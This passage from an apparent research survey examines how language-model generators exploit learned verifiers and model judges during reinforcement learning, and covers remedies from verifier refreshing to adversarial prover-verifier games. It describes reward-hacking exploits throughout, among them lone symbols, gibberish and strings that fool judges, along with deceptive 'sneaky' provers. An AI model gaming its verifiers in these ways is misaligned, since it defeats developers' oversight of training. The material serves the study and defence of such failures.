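Later work measures the same divergence with verifiers that developers might use in practice. Rule-based checks in mathematics rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting, so Huang and colleagues added a language model as a second stage. The model checked only the answers that the rules had rejected, comparing each with the known answer.

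They then fine-tuned the second-stage model, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 20,000 examples that matched GPT-4o's verdicts. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) both improved on a static test set, but it did worse than before as a source of reward. After about 450 iterations, the training score rose sharply above GPT-4o's score, which fell steeply towards the end of the run, and accuracy on benchmarks collapsed. The best checkpoint trained with it averaged 55.6% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% using the model before fine-tuning and 55.0% using the rules alone.

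The same verifier failed on two other training sets. The scores diverged at about step 400 on a second mathematics set and after about 200 steps on general science questions. After training on the science questions, the generator scored 35.9% on a benchmark, down from 36.4% before training. Training on the rules alone gave 41.4%.

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. In one case, the known answer was 0.3 and the generator answered with a single symbol. In its written reasoning, the verifier described this symbol as the set {0.3} and concluded that the two answers were equivalent. It had apparently filled in the missing number from the known answer in its prompt. The verifier made this mistake even though it had the right answer and only had to compare two short expressions.

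GPT-4o supplied the fine-tuning labels and also served as the external judge. The verifier's scores therefore diverged from those of the model it had been trained to imitate, much as the proxies' scores diverged from the gold model's in the study by Gao and colleagues. The gap would not show any errors the verifier had learned from GPT-4o.

Huang and colleagues next tested many verifiers on 13 types of fake answer, including symbols, gibberish, and sentences claiming that the answer was correct. The table compares three that they also used in training runs with the two-stage design.

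| Second-stage verifier | Precision / recall on answers the rules rejected | Average success of the 13 attacks | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model, not fine-tuned | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | No divergence |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | Diverged after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify 3B, gives a verdict without reasoning | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | Gap stayed below 0.004 |

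The first row shows that an attack test can overpredict exploitation during training. The untuned model accepted lone symbols in 23.6% of tests, but the generator trained against it didn't exploit this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, a stronger generator could exploit the same verifier.

They recommend discriminative verifiers like xVerify because an attack can steer written reasoning. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one training run, and xVerify is twice the size of the other two and was trained on different data. Such robustness can also come with many rejections of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one discriminative reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

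### Short strings

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test model judges on answers with almost no content. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges often accepted single symbols and generic openings to a piece of reasoning, and that larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting them. The average false-positive rate was 6.0% with o1 as the judge, 14.6% with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 80.6% with Llama-3-70B.

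These rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted lone symbols only 0.4% of the time. Their prompt for general-purpose judges included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, which may explain some of the difference, though nobody has isolated the cause. A published attack rate for a judge is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge would perform under another prompt.

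A list of known strings also misses others that fool judges. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searches for new ones among strings the judge would be likely to write where the answer goes. On six open-weight judges, the strings it found pushed false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations, compared with 54–72% for a human-compiled list of ten. *Checking the Checkers* treats these rates as an upper bound. When testers appended realistic strings to answers, the rates were 27.5–58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based judges.

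Whether training finds such a string also depends on how often the generator writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) uses this to estimate exposure, the number of fake answers that a judge would reward per training step. For one judge and two families of strings, the generator wrote the strings in at most 4.4% of its answers to hard problems, and exposure stayed below 0.17 answers per step. The researchers considered that too low to justify a training run, so the prediction for that judge remains untested. Their audit used the same judge prompt and answer-extraction rule as training, which is worth copying because the extraction rule determines which strings reach the judge.

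### Exploitation of rubrics

Exploitation is harder to recognise in long answers to open-ended questions than in a lone brace. Verifiers for these answers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions using such rubrics. Their weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76–82% of criteria, while their stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

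They measured exploitation among the criteria that the generator had just learned to satisfy. Let $A_t$ be the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training verifier credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous one. Let $B_t$ be the part of that set that all three panel members reject at $t$. With $w_c$ as the weight of criterion $c$,

$$\text{exploitation rate at } t = \frac{\sum_{c \in B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

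If the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

With the weaker verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. In medical runs with the weaker verifier, the rate climbed by about 25 percentage points whether the generator had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Each configuration had only one training run.

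The increase in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its starting level. The generator writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so some criteria switch from rejected to credited by chance, and some of these switches will be the verifier's ordinary false positives. The rate could therefore be well above zero without training.

The panel's accuracy matters most for the stronger verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, which averages the accuracy on passed and failed criteria and is scored here out of 100. The panel members scored 79.4–81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier, scored 80.1–80.2. Since it matched the experts as closely as its judges did, some of the 15–28% may be panel error. The weaker verifier scored 74.5–76.3. Its failure also shows up on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark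 with physician-written rubrics, where the generator's score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Most of the false credits were ordinary mistakes in which the verifier credited a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a passage that was only on the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

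### Remedies that leave the verifier fixed

A stronger KL penalty is the easiest change to make, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not raise the gold score the generator could reach at a given distance from its starting point. In their experiments it acted like early stopping and left a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to other settings. Exploitation grew in the rubric runs despite a small penalty. A larger penalty would reduce improvement somewhat and still do little about errors that the original generator often makes.

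Early stopping requires the judge to grade every checkpoint, and it gives up any improvement that might have come later. For rubric tasks, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs only the generator and the rubric. They put the rubric in the generator's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the same generator without the rubric. When the difference stops shrinking, the generator has stopped learning to write as if the rubric were in its prompt. The signal's best value came within 100 steps of the panel's best score in every run. This result is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that exploitation can't be detected from logs alone, because the rubric's text adds information about the task.

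Stopping training at the right time cannot undo errors the generator has already learned. In the medical run with the weaker verifier, stopping at the HealthBench peak would have given a score of 0.293 instead of 0.277 at the last evaluation, still below the 0.319 reached in the run with the stronger verifier.

That makes a stronger verifier the more effective remedy here, though it is much more expensive to run. Developers have to judge its strength while a generator trains against it, since the fine-tuned mathematics verifier was more accurate on static tests but easier to exploit. A better verifier also applies a bad rubric more faithfully. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers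 were about 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less factually correct and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalised false or irrelevant material. An external judge using the same rubric would miss this problem, so at least some of the outside grading should be done without the rubric.

Using several verifiers helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, independently. Requiring an answer to pass both lets through only 1% of wrong answers, but it also rejects 19% of correct ones. A wrong answer that both verifiers accept still gets through. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B make a similar mix of errors, which suggests that shared mistakes are common. How the developer combines the verdicts also matters. The two-stage mathematics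 verifier accepted an answer if either stage did, which recovered correct answers that one stage had rejected but let the generator exploit the weaker stage.

Developers can also train the verifier on known attacks, or write a rule against each one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that verifiers trained to resist its ten strings almost never accepted them. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, describes a training run in which an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the model judge to accept wrong results. A general check on style stopped this. For medical questions, Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, subtract reward when the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is" or when too much text comes before that section. They report less exploitation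 with good accuracy.

Patches like these take little effort, but each one covers an attack that somebody has already seen. The phrase penalty could miss an answer given away in unusual words, or punish an honest conclusion that resembles a listed phrase. The search in *AdvJudge-Zero* found strings that worked better than the compiled ones, so near-perfect resistance to a published list is weak evidence of resistance to other strings. A patched verifier is also a new fixed verifier, so the developer has to train the generator against it and read the newly accepted answers to find what it still gets wrong.

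## Updating a separate verifier as the generator changes

A fixed verifier becomes outdated as the generator changes, because it was trained on an earlier generator's answers. The basic remedy is to sample answers from the current generator (on-policy answers), obtain a ground-truth label for each, and train the verifier on these labeled answers. The generator then continues training against the updated verifier.

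A generator that learns to exploit its verifier produces many of the examples needed to correct the verifier. Suppose the proof grader accepts circular proofs, and 1% of the original generator's proofs are circular. A thousand labeled proofs would include about ten circular ones, perhaps too few for the grader to learn to reject them. If training the generator raises the share to 30%, a new sample of the same size would include about 300.

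### Frequency, labels and old examples

The longer the developer waits to update the verifier, the further an exploit can spread. If the odds of a circular proof rise by 5% with each generator update, circular proofs that start at 1% of the output reach 1.2% after three updates, 10% after 50 and 57% after 100. Frequent verifier updates stop this growth early, but they leave fewer examples to learn from. At 1.2%, a sample of 200 proofs contains two or three circular ones. The developer can find more by labeling mainly proofs that the verifier accepted, since every successful exploit is among them. The sample should still include some rejected proofs, or the verifier won't learn which correct proofs it wrongly rejects.

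The cost of labels largely determines how often a developer can update the verifier. When problems have known answers, a program can label every solution in every batch, so the verifier can train at every step. Expert grades for proofs are slow and expensive, so occasional updates are more realistic. Labels from a stronger model cost less, but they pass that model's errors on to the verifier. Using the verifier's own verdicts as labels costs almost nothing but leaves its consistent mistakes uncorrected.

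The developer also has to decide how many old examples to keep. A verifier that trains only on the newest answers may lose the ability to detect errors that the generator has stopped making, and the generator could then return to them. Keeping all the old examples reduces this risk but makes each refresh slower.

### Four rounds of refreshing

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested several of these choices in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns people's preferences and then scores the generator's outputs. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat the whole cycle with fresh preferences.

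Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human graders. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. A new 70-million-parameter proxy learned from these marks, and the generator trained against it for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at those distances if the generator restarted from its original weights each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores also shrank from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth under every option tested. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once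 the generator moved far enough from its starting point.

Training the verifier on preference data from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it had four times as much data as a verifier trained on the latest round alone. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds to keep the amount of data constant, the result was only slightly better than using the latest data. Most of the advantage may therefore come from having more labels rather than from keeping examples of old errors.

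Fresh answers helped even without more labels. A fourth-round verifier trained only on the latest data prevented the collapse at large distances, although it had the same number of labels as the first-round verifier. This comparison is the study's best evidence for on-policy labels, but it rests on four runs, while most other settings had eight.

Combining the verifiers was less useful than keeping all the data. Averaging the scores or weights of all the proxies so far did no better than using the newest one. With larger proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores came close to keeping all the data.

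A better verifier often failed to fix a generator that had already learned to exploit an older one. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a blend of earlier weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original weights was the most reliable choice, but it discarded whatever else the generator had learned.

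The gold model makes this a favourable test of refreshing the verifier, because its labels are consistent and free, whereas human graders disagree and get tired. The models were also small, so the gains may level off at a different point in a larger system.

### How Tango alternates the two models

*RL Tango* (2025) updates the verifier much more often and never restarts the generator. Its method, Tango, trains two 7-billion-parameter language models on mathematics problems with known answers. The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps, then training alternates between three generator updates and one verifier update.

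In a generator update, the generator writes five solutions to each problem, dividing each into marked steps. A rule-based check of the final answer gives an outcome reward of 1 or 0. The verifier reads the problem and the solution but not the known answer. It analyzes each step in writing and marks it correct or incorrect. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step marked correct earns $1/K$ and each step marked incorrect earns $-1/K$.

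The algorithm then computes separate advantages for the two rewards. Every token in a solution has the same outcome advantage. A token's step advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so it can vary within a solution. The total is

$$A_t = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{step},t}$$

Under GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, partly to limit exploitation late in the run. Step rewards can still matter early on because they add up over many steps, but by the end nearly all of the reward comes from the known answer.

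In a verifier update, the verifier writes several analyses of the same solution, each ending in a verdict on the whole solution. An analysis earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the known correctness of the final answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. This training uses no human labels for individual steps.

The verifier's reward thus depends on its final verdict, while the generator's depends on the verifier's step marks. A verifier could earn full reward while marking steps badly, but this one's step marks became fairly good. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with annotated errors, the trained verifier averaged 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size and family. The score is high only when a model does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

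Training the verifier this way failed at first. Most of the early solutions were wrong, so the verifier quickly learned to call everything incorrect, which was enough to get most of its reward. This kind of collapse is hard to reverse because once every sampled verdict on a correct solution is "incorrect", all the advantages are zero.

Tango prevents the collapse by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution. It multiplies each advantage in the verifier's update by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind. With 25 correct solutions and 225 wrong ones, each correct solution counts three times as much as each wrong one, and the correct solutions' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 25%. The weighting has to start early because it has no effect once the advantages are zero.

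### What the verifier's updates contributed

After 200 generator updates, GRPO with Tango averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO with only the outcome reward averaged 37.0%. On four benchmarks outside mathematics, the averages were 61.1% and 57.6%. Gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO with Tango matched the final accuracy of plain GRPO after only 60 generator updates, though this comparison leaves out the compute used to run and train the verifier. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition doubled from 10% to 20%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain was from three correct answers to six.

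These comparisons add step rewards and verifier updates at the same time. *RL Tango* separates them only on a toy task, in which two 1.5-billion-parameter models join the last letters of a list of words. A program can check every step of this task.

The generator did best when both models trained. With a fixed verifier, its accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 steps, improved as $\alpha$ shrank, and ended below that of plain GRPO, which used no verifier model. On this task, step rewards helped the generator only when the verifier was updated too.

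The run with the fixed verifier does not look like exploitation, though. Exploitation usually produces early gains followed by a decline, whereas this generator made no progress at first because the verifier's step marks were inaccurate. The verifier had been trained for only a few dozen steps, mainly to learn the format. A more informative test would be to train the verifier properly on the original generator's solutions, freeze it, and then train the generator against it. One ablation trains a verifier against a fixed generator, but no run uses that verifier to train a generator.

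*RL Tango* argues that its verifier resists exploitation because it samples written judgments, so the same step can get different marks. This randomness probably gives less protection than the paper suggests. GRPO responds to average reward over many samples, so a flawed step that the verifier accepts nine times out of ten still earns a high average reward. The evidence for resistance is also indirect. Benchmark scores improved, but no external judge checked the steps that the verifier accepted.

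Tango always uses known answers to reward both the generator and the verifier. Its experiments therefore support adding rewards from a step-level verifier that is updated during training, but they can't show that co-training works without known answers.

### Other ways to label the verifier

PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, also uses known answers and updates its verifier at every step. The verifier is a language model, but it does not write verdicts. Its score for a token comes from comparing two probabilities:

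$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ only sets the scale. Both models start as copies of the generator, so every score is zero at first. Training raises the total score of solutions whose final answers are correct and lowers it for the rest. If the verifier assigns a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token's score is about $0.69\beta$. PRIME therefore scores every token without step labels and adds these scores to the outcome reward.

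Cui and colleagues report a 6.9% improvement over outcome rewards alone and say that updating the verifier during the run is key to the method's success. This kind of verifier may need frequent updates. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites findings that scores based on probability ratios may generalise worse to new kinds of answers than scores from a dedicated output layer, possibly because the ratio-based scores rely more on superficial features of individual tokens.

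Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, provide a more direct test of updating. They trained generators against fixed and updated versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which sees the reference answer as well as the solution. In each step of the updated version, the generator writes 16 solutions per problem, and a rule-based check selects one that is correct. An assistant language model rewrites this solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. The verifier then learns to score the original above the rewrite by minimising

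$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{original})-R(\text{rewrite})\big)$$

where $R$ is the verifier's score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability.

The rules are a good source of correct examples, since 96% of the solutions they accepted on a test set were correct, although they missed 37% of all correct solutions. Hong and colleagues also use the rules to confirm that each rewrite is wrong. This is less reliable, since 28% of the solutions the rules rejected on the same test set were correct. The share of mislabeled rewrites is probably much lower, because the assistant writes them to be wrong.

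With the fixed verifier, the training score of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator jumped to nearly 1 at about step 120, while its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell. Its final scores on five benchmarks average 29.2%, down from 54.9% before training. (The paper prints 38.9%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) With the updated verifier, the training score stayed near 0.5 and the benchmark average rose to 58.0%. A smaller generator from another model family showed the same contrast.

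Because both runs began with the same verifier, this is good evidence that the updates prevented exploitation. A static test would not have shown the difference, since the verifier scored 89.4% before training and the updated version stayed near 89.7%. On these problems, however, the updated verifier was only slightly better than having no learned verifier, since using the rules alone as the reward gave 57.5%.

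Cooper's updates also leave out the generator's exploits. The most damaging errors are wrong solutions that the generator wrote and the verifier accepted, but Cooper's wrong examples are rewrites of correct solutions. Cooper also skips the verifier update for any problem where the rules accept none of the 16 solutions. It may therefore prevent exploitation from taking hold but be unable to reverse it.

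Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use the verifier to give feedback instead of reward. They train it first, using self-trained verification (STV). A model given a reference solution, which makes mistakes easier to find, writes feedback on the generator's attempt. The verifier starts as the same model but is given only the attempt, and it learns to reproduce that feedback. It also earns reward when its verdict matches the known answer.

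The verifier then stays frozen during verifier-in-the-loop training (ViL). The generator writes a solution, the verifier comments, and the generator revises until the verifier accepts or the loop reaches its round limit. Reward depends only on whether the last solution reaches the known answer. If the generator gets the verifier to accept a wrong solution, the loop ends and the generator gets no reward, so the reward discourages exploitation even though the verifier is fixed. The two models train in separate stages, so ViL isn't co-training, although a developer could alternate between the stages.

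ViL started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary training and raised its first-attempt accuracy from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Much of this gain did not depend on the trained verifier. On both sets combined, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator used its own feedback, and to 31.2% with the STV verifier. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4% with the generator's own feedback and 43.3% with the STV verifier.

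Wu and Raghunathan measured a form of exploitation at test time, when no weights change. With an untrained verifier, scores rose over successive revisions while accuracy stayed flat. When the two verifiers accepted equal shares of solutions, accepted solutions were three to five times as likely to be correct under STV as with the untrained verifier.

The methods differ in how directly they measured exploitation.

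| Method | When the verifier trains | Source of its labels | Evidence on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF, Wolf and colleagues | Between rounds of 6,000 generator steps | A gold model's preferences | Direct comparison of proxy and gold scores |
| Tango, *RL Tango* | After every three generator updates | Known answers | Inference from benchmark scores |
| PRIME, Cui and colleagues | At every step | Known answers | Benchmark scores, and a comparison of updated and fixed verifiers |
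| Cooper, Hong and colleagues | At every step | Rule-checked correct solutions and model-written wrong ones | Comparison of training score with test accuracy |
| STV and ViL, Wu and Raghunathan | Before the generator trains | Reference solutions and known answers | Comparison of score and accuracy at test time only |

### When the two models fall out of step

A separate verifier can learn more slowly than the generator, which can then learn to make an error before the verifier learns to reject it. If the verifier is also updated only occasionally, the average score in the training log rises between updates while accuracy stays flat or falls. The score then drops when the new verifier takes over.

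To interpret such a drop, the developer should score the same answers with both versions of the verifier. If the average score is 0.80 with the old version and 0.55 with the new one, the drop comes entirely from the change of verifier. Fresh ground-truth labels can show whether the new version's lower scores are more accurate. If the drops shrink over successive refreshes, the developer is probably correcting exploits faster than the generator finds new ones. If they stay the same size, the generator may be finding new exploits as fast as the developer corrects old ones.

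When a verifier trains at every step, its errors don't visibly rise between updates and fall after each one. The developer can instead detect lag by recording the verifier's errors on each new batch before training it on that batch. A rising false-positive rate means the verifier is falling behind the generator. Measuring after the update would hide some of these errors, because the verifier would already have trained on those answers.

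A verifier can also become so strict that it rejects everything. Accuracy is a poor warning sign, because if 90% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects them all is 90% accurate. The log should show separately how many correct solutions and how many wrong ones the verifier accepts, since both counts fall to zero when it rejects everything.

If the verifier gives each answer a single score and that score is the only reward, a collapse stops the generator from learning, because all its advantages are zero too. The log shows a flat score, no variation within groups, and almost no change in the generator's weights. The same pattern appears when the verifier is accurate but the generator can't solve any of the problems, so the developer needs ground-truth labels to tell which model is causing it.

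Step rewards can make a collapse look different. Under Tango's formula, a verifier that marks every step incorrect gives each step $-1/5$ in a five-step solution and $-1/10$ in a ten-step one. In a group with one of each, the average step reward is about $-0.13$, so steps in the longer solution get positive advantages and steps in the shorter one get negative advantages. This would push the generator towards solutions with more steps, correct or not. A rising number of steps with almost no "correct" marks would be a warning sign.

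In Tango, the outcome reward helps both models recover when the verifier is too strict. The generator keeps improving, so the verifier receives more correct solutions and can earn more reward by accepting them. If the verifier's score were the generator's only reward, the generator would stop improving and its solutions would remain mostly wrong, so the verifier could keep earning most of its reward by rejecting them.

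Tango uses a fixed ratio of three generator updates to one verifier update because its generator learned more slowly. A developer could instead pause the generator whenever the verifier does badly on newly labeled answers. This rule needs to limit both false positives and false negatives, because a verifier that rejects everything has no false positives. For example, the generator might continue training only while the verifier accepts at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 80% of correct ones. If more training doesn't bring the verifier within these limits, the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest returning the generator to a checkpoint from before it learned the exploit.

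## Training the generator and verifier as opponents

When a verifier trains on correctness labels, both models can receive full reward at once, as when the generator writes a correct proof and the verifier accepts it. Adversarial training instead rewards the verifier for rejecting the generator's answers and the generator for getting them accepted, so whatever one model gains, the other loses.

The result depends heavily on what the verifier is rewarded for detecting. In the earliest version, it is rewarded for spotting any answer the generator wrote, right or wrong. Later versions reward it only for spotting wrong answers, or only for finding flaws that an outside check confirms.

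### Generative adversarial networks

The idea goes back to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, tested on small images. The generator produces images. The verifier, which they call the discriminator, sees real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Nobody has to grade the images, because the developer knows where each one came from. The verifier raises and the generator lowers the same quantity:

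$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

$D(x)$ is the verifier's probability that $x$ is real, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real examples, and $p_g$ is the distribution of generated ones. For a given generator, the best possible verifier is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Suppose a developer trained a proof-writer this way, with textbook proofs as the real examples. If 1% of textbook proofs and 30% of generated ones are circular, a verifier that looks only for circularity gives circular proofs a score of about 0.03, and the generator learns to write fewer of them. That pressure ends once circular proofs make up 1% of the generator's output too. A correct proof by a method that no textbook uses gets a score of 0. If the generator matches the textbooks exactly, the verifier gives every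 proof 0.5 and is useless as a grader.

Labels based on origin therefore teach imitation, which suits some tasks. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (Saeed, Tse and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a system that outlines prostate tumours on scans. Experts' outlines are labeled correct and generated outlines incorrect, regardless of accuracy. For each new scan, the generator is then trained to raise the verifier's score until the score levels off. After training on related tasks and fine-tuning on 64 labeled examples, the system reportedly performed at the level of a trained clinician. Imitation is a reasonable goal for this task because an expert's outline is the standard for a good answer, whereas a proof can be valid without resembling any textbook proof.

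Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the verifier reaches its optimum at every step and each update changes the generated distribution directly. Real training changes network weights instead, and their experiments updated the verifier only once per generator update. They also report that early in training, the verifier can reject generated images so confidently that the generator gets almost no gradient, a problem they reduce by changing the generator's objective. The generator can also collapse onto a narrow range of outputs if it trains for too long between verifier updates, much as a language model can end up repeating one trick that an outdated verifier accepts.

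### A game with two numbers

A much smaller game shows why such training can fail to settle. The generator adjusts one number, $g$, to lower the product $gv$, and the verifier adjusts another, $v$, to raise it. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses a family of games that includes this one. In the paper's version, the only real example sits at 0 on a line, the generator's only output sits at $g$, and $gv$ measures how strongly the verifier marks that output as fake. The solution is $g=0$ and $v=0$, where the output matches the real example and the verifier doesn't push it in either direction.

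With a step size of $h$, the updates are

$$g_{t+1}=g_t-h\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+h\,g_t$$

If the verifier stays fixed at $v=1$ and $h$ is 0.1, $g$ falls by 0.1 at every step. Starting from 1, it reaches the right answer after ten steps. It then keeps falling without limit while its score keeps improving, which is a simple case of a generator exploiting a fixed verifier.

Now let both update at the same time, starting from $g=1$ and $v=0$. After one step the pair is at (1, 0.1), and after two it is at (0.99, 0.2). Because $v$ grows for as long as $g$ is positive, it is near its peak when $g$ reaches 0, and it pushes $g$ past the solution. The process then repeats on the other side. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

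$$g_{t+1}^2+v_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)(g_t^2+v_t^2)$$

so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ at every step. The pair completes a circle in about 63 steps, and after 100 steps it is about 1.64 from the solution. Updating the verifier has stopped the generator from running off in one direction, but neither model settles. A smaller step only slows the spiral. With $h$ at 0.01, the pair takes 1,000 steps to turn through nearly the same angle, and its distance grows to about 1.05.

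Alternating the updates, so that the verifier responds to the generator's new position, stops the outward drift. The distance then stays between about 0.98 and 1.03, but the two models keep circling indefinitely. Mescheder and colleagues find the same kind of cycle in their games, and giving either model more updates per turn doesn't remove it.

Damping can make the pair converge. One form penalizes the verifier for a steep slope, which changes its update to $v_{t+1}=v_t+h(g_t-\gamma v_t)$. With $\gamma$ at 1 and $h$ at 0.1, the distance from the solution falls below 0.01 within 100 simultaneous steps. At that step size, the pair would still spiral outward if $\gamma$ were below 0.1. In a full GAN, the penalty applies to how sharply the verifier's score changes around real or generated examples. Mescheder and colleagues prove that this makes training converge if it starts close enough to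 the solution and takes small enough steps. Adding random noise to the examples also works with the usual GAN objective, but not in the plain product game, where the noise averages out.

These results don't establish how language models will behave. The generator in the game follows the verifier's gradient, whereas GRPO uses only the scores of sampled answers. At the game's solution, the verifier scores all outputs equally, but a verifier trained with correctness labels can still learn when the generator is good. The convergence proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the real examples exactly. The game is an imperfect guide even for image generators, because a variant called WGAN-GP fails to converge in it but has worked well in practice, as Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can also stop a run at a good checkpoint, whether or not training would eventually converge.

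To check for forgotten exploits, the developer can save answers from earlier generators, score them with each new verifier, and look for exploits that used to fail and now pass.

### Letting the verifier commit first

Prover-verifier games replace origin labels with correctness labels but keep part of the conflict between generator and verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question and the generator, called the prover, sends it a message. The verifier earns reward for the right answer, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. Their interests therefore conflict only when the right answer is "no".

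In a good outcome, some prover can get the verifier to accept every true "yes" (completeness), and no prover can get it to accept a false one (soundness). Anil and colleagues prove that the order in which the players choose their strategies determines whether the game reaches such an outcome. The player that chooses first has to allow for the other's best response.

| Who commits first | Result |
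|---|---|
| The prover | The prover does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer |
| Neither; they choose together | A good outcome is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message |
| The verifier, before seeing the question | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Any order, if the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy | The verifier can adopt a rule that always gives that question's answer, so it learns no general check |

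If the prover commits to a strategy first, giving the verifier useful information hurts the prover, because the verifier would use it to answer "no" when "no" is correct. If the verifier commits first, the prover will find any weakness in its check, so the verifier does best with a check that only a valid proof can pass.

Gradient training doesn't enforce either order. Anil and colleagues alternated updates and then tested whether the verifier could have committed first. They froze it and either kept training the prover against it or optimized the messages directly. In one task, the verifier had to tell the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could inspect only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. Their verifier rejected every false claim from the strengthened prover and 99% of those from optimized messages. A second verifier had trained with a prover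 that always argued for the right answer, and it rejected none. Both accepted every true claim. (The tables call the rejection figures precision, but precision can't be zero when the verifier accepts every true claim. The captions call them specificity, which fits.)

The second verifier had learned to accept messages without checking them because it trained with a helpful partner. Its accuracy during training could not have revealed this, because that partner never sent misleading messages.

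### Helpful and deceptive provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used GPT-4-family models and grade-school mathematics problems, which are now dated, but they also tested whether people could check the results.

One prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the deceptive, or "sneaky", role. The verifier is a much smaller model, trained on problems with known answers to score correct solutions above wrong ones. This is adversarial training of a reward model, in which the deceptive role supplies the difficult examples.

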